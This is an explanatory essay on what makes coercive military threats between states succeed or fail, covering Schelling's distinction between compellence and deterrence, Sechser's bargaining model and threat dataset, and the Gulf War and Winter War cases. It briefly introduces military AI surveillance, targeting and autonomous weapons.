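# What predicts the success of coercive threats, and how AI capabilities could change it

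## What a compellent threat is and how its success is counted

A compellent threat is a demand that another state change the status quo, backed by a threat of force if it refuses. Governments have made such threats to claim territory, expel foreign troops, collect reparations and remove leaders. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in the 1960s, and political scientists have since tried to explain why these threats fail more often than they succeed, even when a strong state makes them against a weak one. A newer question is whether threats are more likely to work when they come from states that use AI to find targets, plan strikes and guide weapons, as armed forces are now beginning to do.

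The 1990–91 Kuwait crisis is a useful first case. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and annexed it. On 29 November, the UN Security Council, in *Resolution 678* (1990), demanded that Iraq comply with the Council's earlier resolutions, gave it until 15 January 1991, and authorised member states to use "all necessary means" after that date. President George H. W. Bush said in his *Radio Address to the Nation on the Persian Gulf Crisis* (1991) that Iraq would withdraw, "preferably by choice; by force, if need be."

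The foreign ministers of the United States and Iraq talked for almost seven hours in Geneva on 9 January without reaching an agreement. Five days later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Buildup to Gulf War*, the Iraqi National Assembly unanimously backed Saddam Hussein's stand of "no concessions", and the deadline passed with no move to pull out. Combat began on 16 January. Bush told Congress, in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the Persian Gulf Conflict* (1991), that peaceful means "had not and would not compel Iraq to withdraw". After six weeks of war, the last 100 hours of it on the ground, he announced in his *Address to the Nation on the Suspension of Allied Offensive Combat Operations* (1991) that Kuwait was free. The coalition's threat failed even though the coalition got what it had demanded, because it had to fight a war to get it.

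### Coercion and brute force

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished taking what you want from making someone give it to you. He called the first brute force, which depends only on whether one side is strong enough to overcome the other. The second is coercion, which exploits the other side's wants and fears but leaves the decision to them. A coercer therefore does best when it never has to carry out the threat.

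Brute force, unlike coercion, can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. In Schelling's example, a policeman can knock a man out, but to get him to jail on his own legs, the policeman needs a hold that hurts until the man walks. At the end of the Gulf War, the coalition could drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait without Iraq's consent, but it could not so easily find the mines Iraq had laid, recover every prisoner or have the annexation rescinded. Bush needed Iraq to cooperate on these, and he made a formal cease-fire conditional on its doing so.

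Coercion includes both deterrence and compellence. A state makes a deterrent threat to stop another state from changing the status quo, and a compellent threat to bring a change about. Bush made both kinds in a letter to Saddam Hussein, reproduced in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (Fitzwater, 1991). He demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait, which was a compellent threat, and warned it not to use chemical or biological weapons or destroy Kuwait's oil fields, which was a deterrent one.

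A coercer can also threaten either punishment or denial. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military readers, describes punishment as a threat to inflict pain and denial as a threat to make the other side's military effort fail. Bush again used both, writing that Iraq would not be able to hold on to Kuwait (denial) and that Saddam Hussein would "lose more than Kuwait" by staying (punishment).

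### Why compelling may be harder than deterring

In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling used cars to explain the difference between deterrent and compellent threats. A driver who parks across a road only has to sit there, and the next driver to come along decides whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone has to drive at it so fast that only the parked driver can prevent a crash. A deterrer prepares its threat and waits, while a compeller has to start something, keep it going without suffering more than it can bear, and be able to stop when the other side gives way.

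Schelling argued that a compellent demand needs a deadline, because without one "tomorrow never comes". The deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. The demand also needs a stopping point, since "go back" leaves open how far, while "stop where you are" is clear. A compeller's promises are also harder to believe than a deterrer's. A deterrer proves its good faith every day that it holds its fire, but a target told to move back a mile now has to trust that the compeller won't demand a second mile later.

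Compliance with a compellent threat is also easier to see than compliance with a deterrent one. Soviet leaders could always claim that they had never meant to attack Western Europe, but in October 1962 they could not pretend that they had been about to remove their missiles from Cuba anyway.

Schelling thought the line between deterrence and compellence was sometimes blurred. President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba was part of a compellent threat, but once the ships were in place they could wait, as in deterrence, and Soviet captains had to decide whether to sail on. He added that the distinction may disappear once fighting starts.

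Later scholars turned these observations into reasons why compellence should fail more often than deterrence. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects four. Schelling argued that the coercer has to move first, which makes the threat less believable. Barry Posen argues that yielding invites more demands, because a state that gives up a province shows that threats work on it, while dropping a planned attack would leave it with everything it started with. Robert Art argues that yielding is humiliating because the target does it in public and under duress. The fourth reason, from psychology, is that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and complying with a compellent threat means giving up something the target already has.

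Ordinary rational-choice reasoning does not explain why compellence would be harder than deterrence. As Schaub (2004) argues in *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory*, a target that only compares the expected outcomes of complying and refusing has no reason to find a demand for action harder to accept than a demand for inaction. The first move, the fear of further demands and the humiliation could each consistently make it harder, but they have to be added to rational-choice theory. Prospect theory explains the difference by how the target makes the decision, because it gives losses more weight than equal gains.

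It is less settled that compellence is harder than deterrence than the number of explanations suggests. Sechser finds that targets complied fully with about 41 percent of compellent threats. He compares this with two studies of deterrent threats made on behalf of third parties, in which Paul Huth put the success rate at about 59 percent and Vesna Danilovic put it at 50 percent. Sechser calls the comparison tentative. States choose when to threaten, and the situations in which they try to deter may differ from those in which they try to compel.

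Part of the gap between the two success rates could also come from the way researchers count. When a threatened attack never comes, a researcher cannot be sure that anyone had planned one, so some cases counted as deterrence successes may not be successes. When a state gives up a town it was holding, that is much better evidence that a threat worked.

### What goes into a threat

Writers on coercion use a handful of words that ordinary speech runs together.

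Capability is the means to carry out the threat. The coalition plainly had it in January 1991, when Bush could tell Saddam Hussein that 28 countries were supplying military units.

A threat's credibility is how likely the target thinks the coercer is to carry it out. Schelling took an example from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive keeps quiet because both men know he can't tell the captain anything if he is dead. The captain has the capability to kill him, but the captive doesn't believe he will.

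Resolve is a state's willingness to stand firm and accept losses in a particular dispute. North Vietnam had far less military power than the United States in the 1960s, but it made victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept, as Biddle recounts. Biddle holds that will usually decides these contests more than raw power does. Resolve is a fact about the state itself, while credibility depends on what the opponent believes, so an opponent may doubt a government that is in fact determined.

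Reputation is what others infer from past conduct. Rome earned a poor reputation for resolve when it failed to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal. When Roman envoys then asked the neighbouring Volciani for an alliance, an elder told them to look for friends somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum. A reputation for restraint concerns whether a state stops once it has what it asked for. A blackmailer who has already come back for a second payment will have trouble persuading anyone that the next one is the last.

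Assurance is the promise that a target will escape punishment and further demands if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener a reason to stop only if he also hears "and if you stop I won't". In the letter to Saddam Hussein, Bush offered some assurance by saying that if Iraq left, its military would "escape destruction" and the country could rejoin the international community. But he gave much more space to the size of the coalition and the firmness of American will.

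These distinctions help narrow down why the coalition's threat to Iraq over Kuwait failed. The coalition had the capability and carried out the threat, so neither weakness nor bluffing explains the failure. Saddam Hussein may not have believed the attack would come, or he may have believed it but preferred war to a public retreat, or doubted that a retreat would end the pressure on him. The outcome looks the same in all three cases, which is one reason researchers who study coercion need archives and experiments as well as counts of wins and losses.

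### How researchers count success

The number of successful threats depends on which cases are counted. Sechser's dataset holds 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened force. It excludes threats between a state and a rebel group. Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea does not qualify, because American forces had not yet crossed and so the warning did not demand a change.

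The word "material" in Sechser's definition settles an old dispute about how to tell compellent threats from deterrent ones. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, two critics of earlier research, had pointed out that the same threat can look deterrent to its maker and compellent to its target. In the 1950s, Washington saw its threats over Taiwan as protecting the status quo, while Beijing saw them as an attempt to force a division of China. Sechser defines the status quo by who actually holds what when the demand arrives, not who ought to hold it.

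The same rule excludes the fait accompli, in which a state seizes something first and the other side must decide whether to fight to get it back. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey each planted flags on the islet of Imia and told the other to drop its claim. Sechser treats such demands as closer to deterrence because the other side could comply by doing nothing.

Sechser also excludes threats between states already at war, because a coercer that is already fighting no longer has to prove that it will start. On 22 February 1991, more than a month into the air campaign, the coalition gave Saddam Hussein until noon the next day to begin withdrawing. He let that deadline pass too, as Bush reported in his *Address to the Nation Announcing Allied Military Ground Action* (1991). Under Sechser's rules, this does not count as another failed threat.

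Sechser then classifies each episode by how far the target voluntarily complied. Compliance is full if the target met the main substance of the demands, partial if it met some but not all of them, and otherwise the episode is coded as non-compliance. The 41 percent success rate counts only full compliance, so a threat that obtained half of what the coercer demanded counts as a failure.

Sechser uses a separate variable, compulsion, to record whether the coercer went on to impose its demands by fighting. Kuwait scores zero on compliance, but the coalition achieved its objectives by force. A researcher who looked only at who held Kuwait in March 1991 would have wrongly counted the threat as a success. Some cases score zero on both variables even though the coercer eventually got what it wanted. In 1979, Iran rejected American demands to free the embassy hostages. It released them in 1981, but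 the threat of force had faded by then, so Sechser doesn't credit the threat with their release.

Sechser also keeps threats that their makers may not have meant. Some are bluffs, tried in the hope of a cheap win. Sometimes a government has decided to attack whatever the answer, as some scholars believe the United States had before it invaded Iraq in 2003. A government may also ask for too much on purpose, as Austria did of Serbia in July 1914, hoping that a refusal would justify a war. (Both examples fall outside the years of the dataset.)

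It makes sense to score a demand as a failure even when whoever made it wanted it to fail, because insincerity is often obvious only afterwards and the target has to respond with the information it has at the time. Removing bluffs in hindsight would also remove the evidence on how targets tell a bluff from a real threat. Keeping them means that the success rate covers all threats, including some that nobody expected to work, so it may understate how often a serious attempt succeeds.

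Sechser's definition of a compellent threat is loose enough to include threats without deadlines, so researchers can test whether a deadline helps. Schelling thought a compellent threat had to have a deadline, and the Security Council gave Iraq one. But explicit deadlines are rare in Sechser's data, apparently because leaders like to keep their options open.

### The three AI capabilities

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in treating AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a nuclear weapon. AI works inside other military systems, and Lonergan lists uses including intelligence analysis, decision support, weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. Three capabilities matter most for threats of force between states.

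AI-enabled surveillance means using AI to find, identify and track people, forces and activity in sensor data and communications. Satellites, drones and listening posts collect far more than analysts can review. Software can scan images and signals as they arrive, pick out what looks like a missile launcher, and follow it from one sighting to the next.

AI-enabled targeting software uses surveillance findings to propose targets, rank them and assign weapons to them. People approve the strikes, sometimes after close study and sometimes after only a brief look. US forces used AI this way in the 2026 war with Iran.

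An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many weapons have some autonomy but don't meet that definition. For example, if an operator picks a vehicle and a drone steers itself around the enemy's countermeasures to hit it, a person has chosen the target. If the operator instead sends the drone to search an area and attack any launcher it detects, the drone selects the target, so it is an autonomous weapon.

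## A bargaining model of threats and why rational coercers still fail

The Security Council demanded that Iraq leave all of Kuwait, but coercers often have more choice about how much to ask for. Stalin did in the autumn of 1939. He feared that Germany would one day attack Leningrad through Finland, and he wanted Finnish land, islands and bases to keep an attacker at a distance.

The Soviet government presented its terms on 14 October. *Before the War*, a newspaper report from that December in Papers Past, lists them from a Finnish government White Book. Finland was to move its border on the Karelian Isthmus westwards, hand over several islands in the Gulf of Finland, and lease the port of Hanko for 30 years as a naval base with up to 5,000 men. According to the report, Finland would lose about 1,000 square miles and get 2,100 elsewhere in exchange. Finland offered all the islands except Hogland,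 which it wanted to discuss further, and refused to lease Hanko.

Moscow replied that its proposals were the minimum, but then changed them. Molotov (1939), in *Letter of M. Molotov, Commissar for Foreign Affairs*, restated a 3 November offer to buy land near Hanko, because the Finns had said they could not accept a foreign base on their territory. At about the same time, Steinhardt (1939), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled that there should be "no great difficulty" reaching a settlement.

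The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had originally demanded, but the war had killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Sechser uses the crisis to introduce a mathematical model of threats in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. Stalin wanted as much as he could get, but he also wanted to avoid a war that might distract him from Germany or bring in Britain, France or the United States. The more he asked for, the more reason Finland had to refuse, and he did not know how much it would concede. His negotiators tried to find out by pointing at a map and asking whether the Finns would give up a particular island. The Finns saw what they were doing and refused to cooperate.

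### The size of the demand

Both sides lose something in a war, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is then worth $30 on average to each person, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range. A theory of failed threats has to explain why two governments fight even when this range exists.

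In Sechser's model, the coercer makes one demand and the target replies once. The target holds something worth 1, such as a province, and the coercer demands a share x of it. If the target accepts, the coercer gets x and the target keeps 1 − x. If it refuses, they fight a war for the whole province. The coercer wins with probability p, and each side bears its own cost of war whether it wins or loses.

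Costs are measured as a share of the prize's value, so a cost of 0.05 means that war would be as bad for a state as losing a twentieth of the province. A state that cares a great deal about the province therefore has a low cost on this scale, even if it expects many casualties, so the model treats high resolve as a low cost of war.

On average, war gives the coercer p minus the coercer's cost of fighting, and gives the target 1 − p minus the target's cost. The target accepts any demand up to p plus its own cost, because conceding that much leaves it no worse off than war would. A coercer that knew the target's cost would demand the most the target would accept, and get it. A stronger coercer would demand more than a weaker one, but both would always succeed.

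Threats can fail when the coercer doesn't know how costly war would be for the target. Sechser supposes that the target is either "tough", with a low cost of war, or "weak", with a high one. The coercer doesn't know which, but it knows the probability τ (tau) that the target is tough.

Only two demands now make sense. The coercer can ask for p plus the tough target's cost, which either type will accept, or p plus the weak target's cost, which a weak target will accept and a tough one will fight over. Any demand in between carries the same risk of war as the higher one for a smaller gain. Any demand above the higher one makes war certain, and any demand below the lower one gets the coercer less without reducing the risk of war.

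Suppose that p is 0.60 and that war would cost the coercer 0.15, a tough target 0.05 and a weak target 0.25. The safe demand is then 0.65 and the risky one is 0.85. If a tough target refuses the risky demand, the coercer gets its payoff from war, which is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45.

| Demand | Tough target | Weak target | Coercer's average gain if τ = 0.3 | Coercer's average gain if τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
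| 0.65 | accepts | accepts | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | fights | accepts | 0.73 | 0.61 |

When τ is 0.3, the coercer asks for 0.85 and fails 30 percent of the time. When τ is 0.6, it asks for 0.65 and always succeeds. To find where it switches, set the average gain from the risky demand equal to the certain gain from the safe one:

τ × (p − coercer's cost) + (1 − τ) × (p + weak cost) = p + tough cost

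Solving for τ gives the threshold, τ*:

τ* = (weak cost − tough cost) / (weak cost + coercer's cost)

Here τ* is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50, so the coercer takes the risk whenever it thinks the target is less than 50% likely to be tough.

Asking for 0.85 when τ is 0.3 is rational even though it leads to war 30 percent of the time, because the coercer's gains in the other 70 percent of cases outweigh its losses from the wars. Sechser also calculates how often threats fail across many crises if τ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The coercer takes the risk in a fraction τ* of crises, and in those crises the target is tough with an average probability of τ*/2, so the overall failure rate is τ*²/2, or 12.5 percent with the numbers above.

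### When the coercer may come back

States often face the same coercer more than once. Sechser adds a second round, in which the coercer may demand something else of equal value. δ (delta) is the value of that second prize at the start, discounted for the delay and for the chance that the second dispute never happens.

A weak target now has a reason to refuse demands it would otherwise accept. If it gives in to a demand that a tough target would have fought over, the coercer learns that it is weak and asks for 0.85 again. If it fights, it can pass for tough and face a demand of only 0.65 next time.

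Take δ = 0.5. A weak target that accepts 0.85 keeps 0.15 now and 0.15 later, which is worth 0.225 in total because the second amount counts for half. If it fights and the coercer takes it for tough, it gets 0.15 from the war and keeps 0.35 later, for a total of 0.325. To win over a weak target, the coercer has to leave it 0.10 more in the first round. In Sechser's solution, the most that a weak target will reliably accept therefore drops from 0.85 to 0.75:

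first-round limit = p + weak cost − δ × (weak cost − tough cost)

The tough target's limit stays at 0.65 and the threshold stays at 0.50. If τ is 0.3, the coercer asks for 0.75 in the first round and still fails 30 percent of the time. By taking that risk, it now also learns from the reply which type of target it faces, so it can choose a second demand that the target will accept.

Fearon saw the same logic in Finland's decision to fight a much larger country. A small state may choose a war it expects to lose so that it gains a reputation for being hard to subjugate.

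### Why power and reputation have unexpected effects

In Sechser's model, stronger coercers fail more often than weaker ones because they can hurt the target more and suffer less themselves. A higher chance of winning, p, does not by itself make failure more likely, since it raises the safe and risky demands equally and so drops out of the threshold.

Suppose the coercer rearms, so that p rises to 0.65 and its own cost falls to 0.10, while the target's cost rises by a fifth, to 0.06 if tough and 0.30 if weak. The threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.60. A coercer that thinks there is a 55 percent chance that the target is tough would have asked for a safe 0.65 before rearming. Now it asks for 0.95, and the target refuses 55 percent of the time. The coercer's average gain rises from 0.65 to 0.73, but more of its threats fail and end in war.

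The result depends on Sechser's assumption that extra military power raises the costs of fighting by the same proportion for tough and weak targets. The model also doesn't imply that failure keeps rising with power forever, because a coercer cannot demand more than the whole prize. If the coercer were so strong that even a tough target would rather give up everything than fight, it could demand everything and always succeed.

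Sechser's other surprising result is that threats are more likely to succeed against targets with a reputation for resolve, because coercers demand less of them. In the numerical example, this happens only when τ passes the threshold of 0.5. Between τ = 0 and τ = 0.5 the coercer keeps demanding 0.85, so a better reputation only makes failure more likely. Above 0.5 the demand falls to 0.65 and threats no longer fail. The coercer bases its demand on how tough it believes the target is, so the targets that fight are the tough ones it thought were probably weak.

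A state can also give in without looking weak. Both types of target accept the safe demand, so a coercer learns nothing when a target agrees to it. Several scholars have observed that states that back down often don't get a reputation for weakness. Sechser replies that reputation may have had its effect earlier, by keeping the demand small, but that claim needs testing against data on the demands themselves.

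*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), an earlier article on Finland, argues that a coercer can compensate a target for the damage to its reputation from giving in, either by asking for less or by offering something in return. The 2,100 square miles Stalin offered Finland look like compensation of this kind. But military strength makes coercers more likely to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, and so to offer too little.

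### Making a threat believable

In Sechser's model, a refusal automatically leads to war, so the target knows the coercer isn't bluffing. Real targets can't be sure of that, and coercers can't be sure how tough their targets are. It would seem easy for each side to settle the other's doubts by telling the truth.

Fearon explains why talk alone does not work. If a target could get a smaller demand by saying that it would fight, a weak target would say so too, and the coercer would learn nothing. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia had reason to talk tough whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

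A costly signal works better because a less resolved state would find it too expensive or risky to send. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they make backing down later more damaging to themselves, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. Political scientists call this punishment audience costs. Leaders sink costs when they spend resources now that they cannot recover whatever happens.

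Suppose a leader would lose 0.10 by going to war and nothing by backing down, and so would back down. If a public threat adds an audience cost of 0.20 to backing down, the leader will prefer war. If the leader instead spends 0.20 on military exercises far from the likely battlefield, the exercises can show how much the leader cares about the dispute, but the money is gone either way, so the leader will still prefer to back down.

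In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, because they incur no audience costs if the other side gives in, whereas they bear sunk costs even then. But tying their hands also creates a greater risk of war, because if the other side stands firm, they can't back down without incurring audience costs.

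Most military preparations have features of both categories. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but also makes victory more likely and so makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down. In Slantchev's model, the chance of winning depends on how much each side has mobilised. When there is no advantage in striking first, a state that mobilises three times as much as its opponent has a 75 percent chance of winning.

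This makes bluffing possible, and it means that two states can mobilise until they end up in a war that neither wanted at the start. Each may mobilise enough to prefer fighting to giving in, but not enough to make the other side give in. By then both may fully understand the situation, so better information would no longer help. In a draft of the article (Slantchev 2004), a challenger that cares little about the territory does not mobilise, one that cares moderately mobilises and attacks, and one that cares most mobilises so heavily that its opponent gives up without a fight.

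A cheap show of force is therefore unlikely to achieve much. Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that gunboat diplomacy works only if the gunboats could make a difference in a real battle. A threat that large may be so expensive that the government making it decides fighting would be easier.

Scholars disagree about how often governments actually tie their hands. Schelling and many later scholars thought that the United States did so throughout the Cold War, with alliances, small garrisons abroad and public commitments. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction: Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders avoid tying their hands and make flexible commitments instead, so that they can stay out of the wrong war. If Reiter is right, targets often have good reason to suspect that a coercer could still back down. Even so, Israeli legislators took both tied hands and sunk costs as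 signs of resolve in a survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*.

### Why assurances matter

The two-round game shows how much a believable assurance is worth to a coercer. Suppose the coercer needs 0.80 of the prize because anything less would be useless to it. In Sechser's solution, a weak target accepts this demand if it expects no second one but refuses it if δ is 0.5, even though the threat and the balance of power are the same in both cases.

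A coercer has good reason to break a promise not to return. Against a weak target, it gets 0.75 in the first round and 0.85 in the second, worth 1.175 in total after discounting. If it could bind itself never to return, it would get 0.85 once. A coercer that wanted only one thing would gain from a binding promise, but one that planned to return would offer the same verbal assurance. Assurances therefore have the same credibility problem as threats, and a bigger army does not solve it.

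The problem is worse when the concession makes the coercer stronger. Sechser keeps p the same in both rounds, but a transfer of territory can change it. If giving up a fortified border raised the coercer's chance of winning the next war from 0.60 to 0.70, its next demand could be 0.10 larger even if it learned nothing new about the target. Fearon's example is Finland. Stalin seems to have thought he needed the islands to defend Leningrad, but the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. He had just imposed his programme on the Baltic states and had no way to commit to stopping there. Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a war that both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

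### What the model leaves out

The target in Sechser's model can only accept or reject the demand, whereas Finland made counteroffers and Stalin revised his terms. This difference may matter less than it seems. Sechser notes that in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model, where the two sides take turns making offers, the first offer is the same as in an ultimatum and the other side accepts it at once. But he warns that small changes to a bargaining model's rules can greatly change its results.

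The model also assumes that both sides calculate well. In laboratory ultimatum games, people often reject offers that seem unfair, even though they then get nothing. Both sides in the model also know p, whereas Stalin thought the Red Army would beat Finland easily. He failed partly because he misjudged the odds, not just because a reasonable gamble went wrong.

Fearon also assumes rational leaders and raises a similar doubt. A rational leader should take an opponent's firmness as a sign that the opponent may be militarily stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

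Finally, each state in the model is a single decision-maker with no allies, rivals or voters. The model therefore leaves out Stalin's worry about intervention by other powers, and the long argument among Finland's leaders about how much land was worth giving up to reduce the risk of war. Audience costs depend on domestic politics, so a model of how they work has to include at least some of it.

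## Two hundred threats compared by power, nuclear weapons and shows of force

In Sechser's bargaining model, strong states can fail more often than weak ones because they ask for more. Sechser assembled the Militarized Compellent Threats dataset from histories and earlier collections of crises. It shows how strong and weak states actually fared between 1918 and 2001.

Sechser counts a threat once for each target, so the Soviet threat against Britain and France during the 1956 Suez crisis counts twice. Several coercers can share a threat, as the NATO states did against Serbia in 1998 and 1999. Demands backed by the same threat count once, as with the list of demands that Japan gave China in 1936. But Britain and France made a new threat with each new demand for German reparations after the First World War, so those crises appear several times. Sechser leaves out demands that coercers only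 hinted at, since a target may ignore a hint only because it misunderstood it.

States made an average of 2.5 such threats a year, but in bursts. They made 25 between 1920 and 1924, when eastern European states were quarrelling over the borders of the former Austria-Hungary, and even more between 1935 and 1939, when Germany and Japan were expanding. They made only six in the late 1920s and early 1950s combined.

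Most threats went from a strong state to a weaker one. There are 242 pairs of coercer and target, counting each coercer separately when several acted together. The coercer was a major power in 134 pairs, and the target was a minor power in 206. Japan made the most threats (28), followed by Britain and the Soviet Union with 26 each and the United States with 21. China received the most (24), largely from Japan. Of the 210 episodes, 123 involved territory and 99 involved a policy. Demands for new leaders (23) and for reparations (15) were much rarer.

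### Why older crisis data could not answer the question

Researchers studying which threats work used to rely on two large datasets built to study the causes of war. The Militarized Interstate Dispute data record cases where one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Many of these are airspace violations or exchanges of fire between border guards, in which neither government demanded anything. The International Crisis Behavior data cover more serious events, but some, such as American aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947 and North Korea's surprise attack on South Korea in 1950, involved no coercive demand. Even with generous matching, Sechser could link only 124 of the 1,881 disputes and 117 of the 435 crises to a compellent threat.

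Both datasets also omit some real threats. Their cases involve military action or a heightened risk of war, so the most successful threats, those the target obeys at once, may not appear in them.

The older data also confuse the results of threats with the results of military action. As Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) point out in *Standoffs*, many studies of coercive diplomacy treat the 1991 Gulf War as a victory for the United States, although its threat had failed. In 1964, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages from rebels in the Congo. The crisis data record this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because Moscow had denounced the rescue, even though the United States had not threatened the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union had conceded nothing.

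An earlier researcher, Walter Petersen, collected 58 compellent threats made between 1848 and 1973. But he assumed that every war began with a failed threat, including the 1973 war, in which Egypt and Syria attacked Israel without first demanding anything. Counting such wars as failed threats makes threats look less effective than they are.

### Success rates in the dataset

Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes. Sechser compares the success rates of different kinds of threat:

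| Kind of threat | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer had the higher military spending | 163 | 59 (36.2%) |
| Coercer had the lower military spending | 47 | 28 (59.6%) |
| Coercer had nuclear weapons and target did not | 33 | 6 (18.2%) |
| Coercer had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 81 (45.8%) |
| Coercer made a show of force | 162 | 81 (50.0%) |
| Coercer made no show of force | 48 | 6 (12.5%) |
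| Coercer was a democracy | 65 | 26 (40.0%) |
| Coercer was not a democracy | 145 | 61 (42.1%) |

These gaps are too large to attribute to chance, except the one between democracies and other states, which chance could easily produce. If military spending made no difference, for example, a gap as wide as the one in the table would appear by chance only about four times in a thousand.

Each comparison relates one characteristic to the outcome and ignores everything else. Nuclear-armed states tend to have large military budgets, so the comparisons by spending and by nuclear weapons partly cover the same threats. Nuclear-armed states also made all their threats after 1945, while the comparison group includes Germany and Japan in the 1930s. Sechser presents the figures as first checks that need to be followed by fuller statistical models.

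### How choosing when to threaten distorts the figures

Governments choose when to threaten, and a weak state has little reason to threaten a stronger one unless it sees a good chance of success. The 47 threats by lower-spending coercers may therefore have been unusually promising, while a strong state can risk failure more often. A state so powerful that its neighbours give it what it wants before it asks would not appear in the dataset at all. Because of these selection effects, the comparison does not show that a state could improve its threats by cutting its military budget.

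Coercers also choose how much to demand, and this alone can hide how much power helps them. A University at Buffalo political scientist gave an example on the blog Duck of Minerva. Two states each want territory from a neighbour. War would leave the strong state with 80 percent of the territory it wants and the weak state with 20 percent. Neither knows how much its neighbour would mind a war. The neighbour is equally likely to see war as equivalent to losing another 1 percent of the territory or another 10 percent.

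The strong state can therefore get 81 percent of the territory without risk, or ask for 90 percent and be refused half the time. The weak state can get 21 percent without risk, or ask for 30 percent and be refused just as often. Both do better on average by taking the risk if war would cost them less than 8 percent of the territory's value.

| | Strong coercer | Weak coercer |
|---|---|---|
| Share demanded | 90% | 30% |
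| Chance that the target accepts | 50% | 50% |
| Share after a war if it refuses | 80% | 20% |
| Average share in the end | 85% | 25% |

If there were 500 crises of each kind, strong and weak states would both succeed about half the time, but the strong states would end up with more than three times as much territory. Someone who counted only successes would wrongly conclude that power was useless.

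Adding more cases would not solve the problem. A researcher would need to know how much each state gained as its power grew, whether through threats, wars or concessions that nobody had to demand. The blog's author knows of no good measure of this and suspects the question may be unanswerable. Sechser's success rates still show that powerful states often fail to get what they demand without fighting, though they don't measure how much those states gain from their power.

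### Whether democracies make more believable threats

In Sechser's data, threats by autocracies succeeded 42.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than threats by democracies. Several studies had found that democracies did better, and political scientists had a good reason to expect this. Elected leaders should face higher audience costs, which would make it easier for them to commit themselves to carrying out a threat. Kenneth Schultz added that opposition parties can make a threat more believable by supporting it, since they would have an interest in exposing a bluff.

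Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, trace the disagreement to the older data. About 85 percent of the cases in the crisis data and about 90 percent of those in the dispute data contain no coercive threat. Very few contain a successful threat by a democracy. When Downes and Sechser used the compellent threats data and controlled for other influences, democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states.

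The political scientists Potter and Baum replied on a London School of Economics blog that democracies differ too much to treat as one group. They argued that voters can punish a broken threat only if they hear about it, which requires an opposition strong enough to expose the failure and media that reach most people. If so, an average across all democracies could hide an effect in some of them. But Potter and Baum tested their claim on 35 years of military disputes, so the objection that most disputes contain no threat may apply to their results too.

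### Whether nuclear weapons help

Sechser and Fuhrmann call themselves nuclear skeptics. They accept that nuclear weapons help a state defend itself, but argue that they are poor tools for changing the status quo. A coercer usually wants to take territory, free hostages or change a policy, and a nuclear strike might destroy what it wants. Using nuclear weapons could also bring sanctions and isolation, and encourage other states to build their own. A state might accept these consequences to avoid destruction, but a coercer's survival is rarely at stake.

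To test this, Sechser and Fuhrmann used a stricter definition of success than Sechser had, counting a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands without the coercer using force. Sechser had counted the Soviet threat against Czechoslovakia in 1968 as a success, but it doesn't meet this definition because Czechoslovakia complied only after minor fighting. Across pairs of coercers and targets, nuclear-armed coercers succeeded 20 percent of the time and other coercers 32 percent.

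They then used a statistical model that accounted for conventional military power, past conflict between the two states, shows of force and what was at stake. The estimated chance of success was 41 percent for a non-nuclear coercer and 29 percent for a nuclear one, but this gap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The raw figures therefore do not show that nuclear weapons make threats fail, but the model found no sign that they help. The results were similar when they counted warheads, accepted partial compliance as success, or looked only at threats made after 1945.

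Sechser and Fuhrmann found little sign that nuclear-armed states succeed less often because they make harder demands. Only 51 percent of nuclear-armed states' demands were about territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. Some of the nuclear-armed states' failed threats demanded things the target could easily have given up, such as the American ships *Pueblo*, which North Korea seized in 1968, and *Mayaguez*, which Cambodia seized in 1975. Sechser and Fuhrmann's results also held when they separated high-stakes from low-stakes threats, and when they modelled the decision to threaten together with the outcome.

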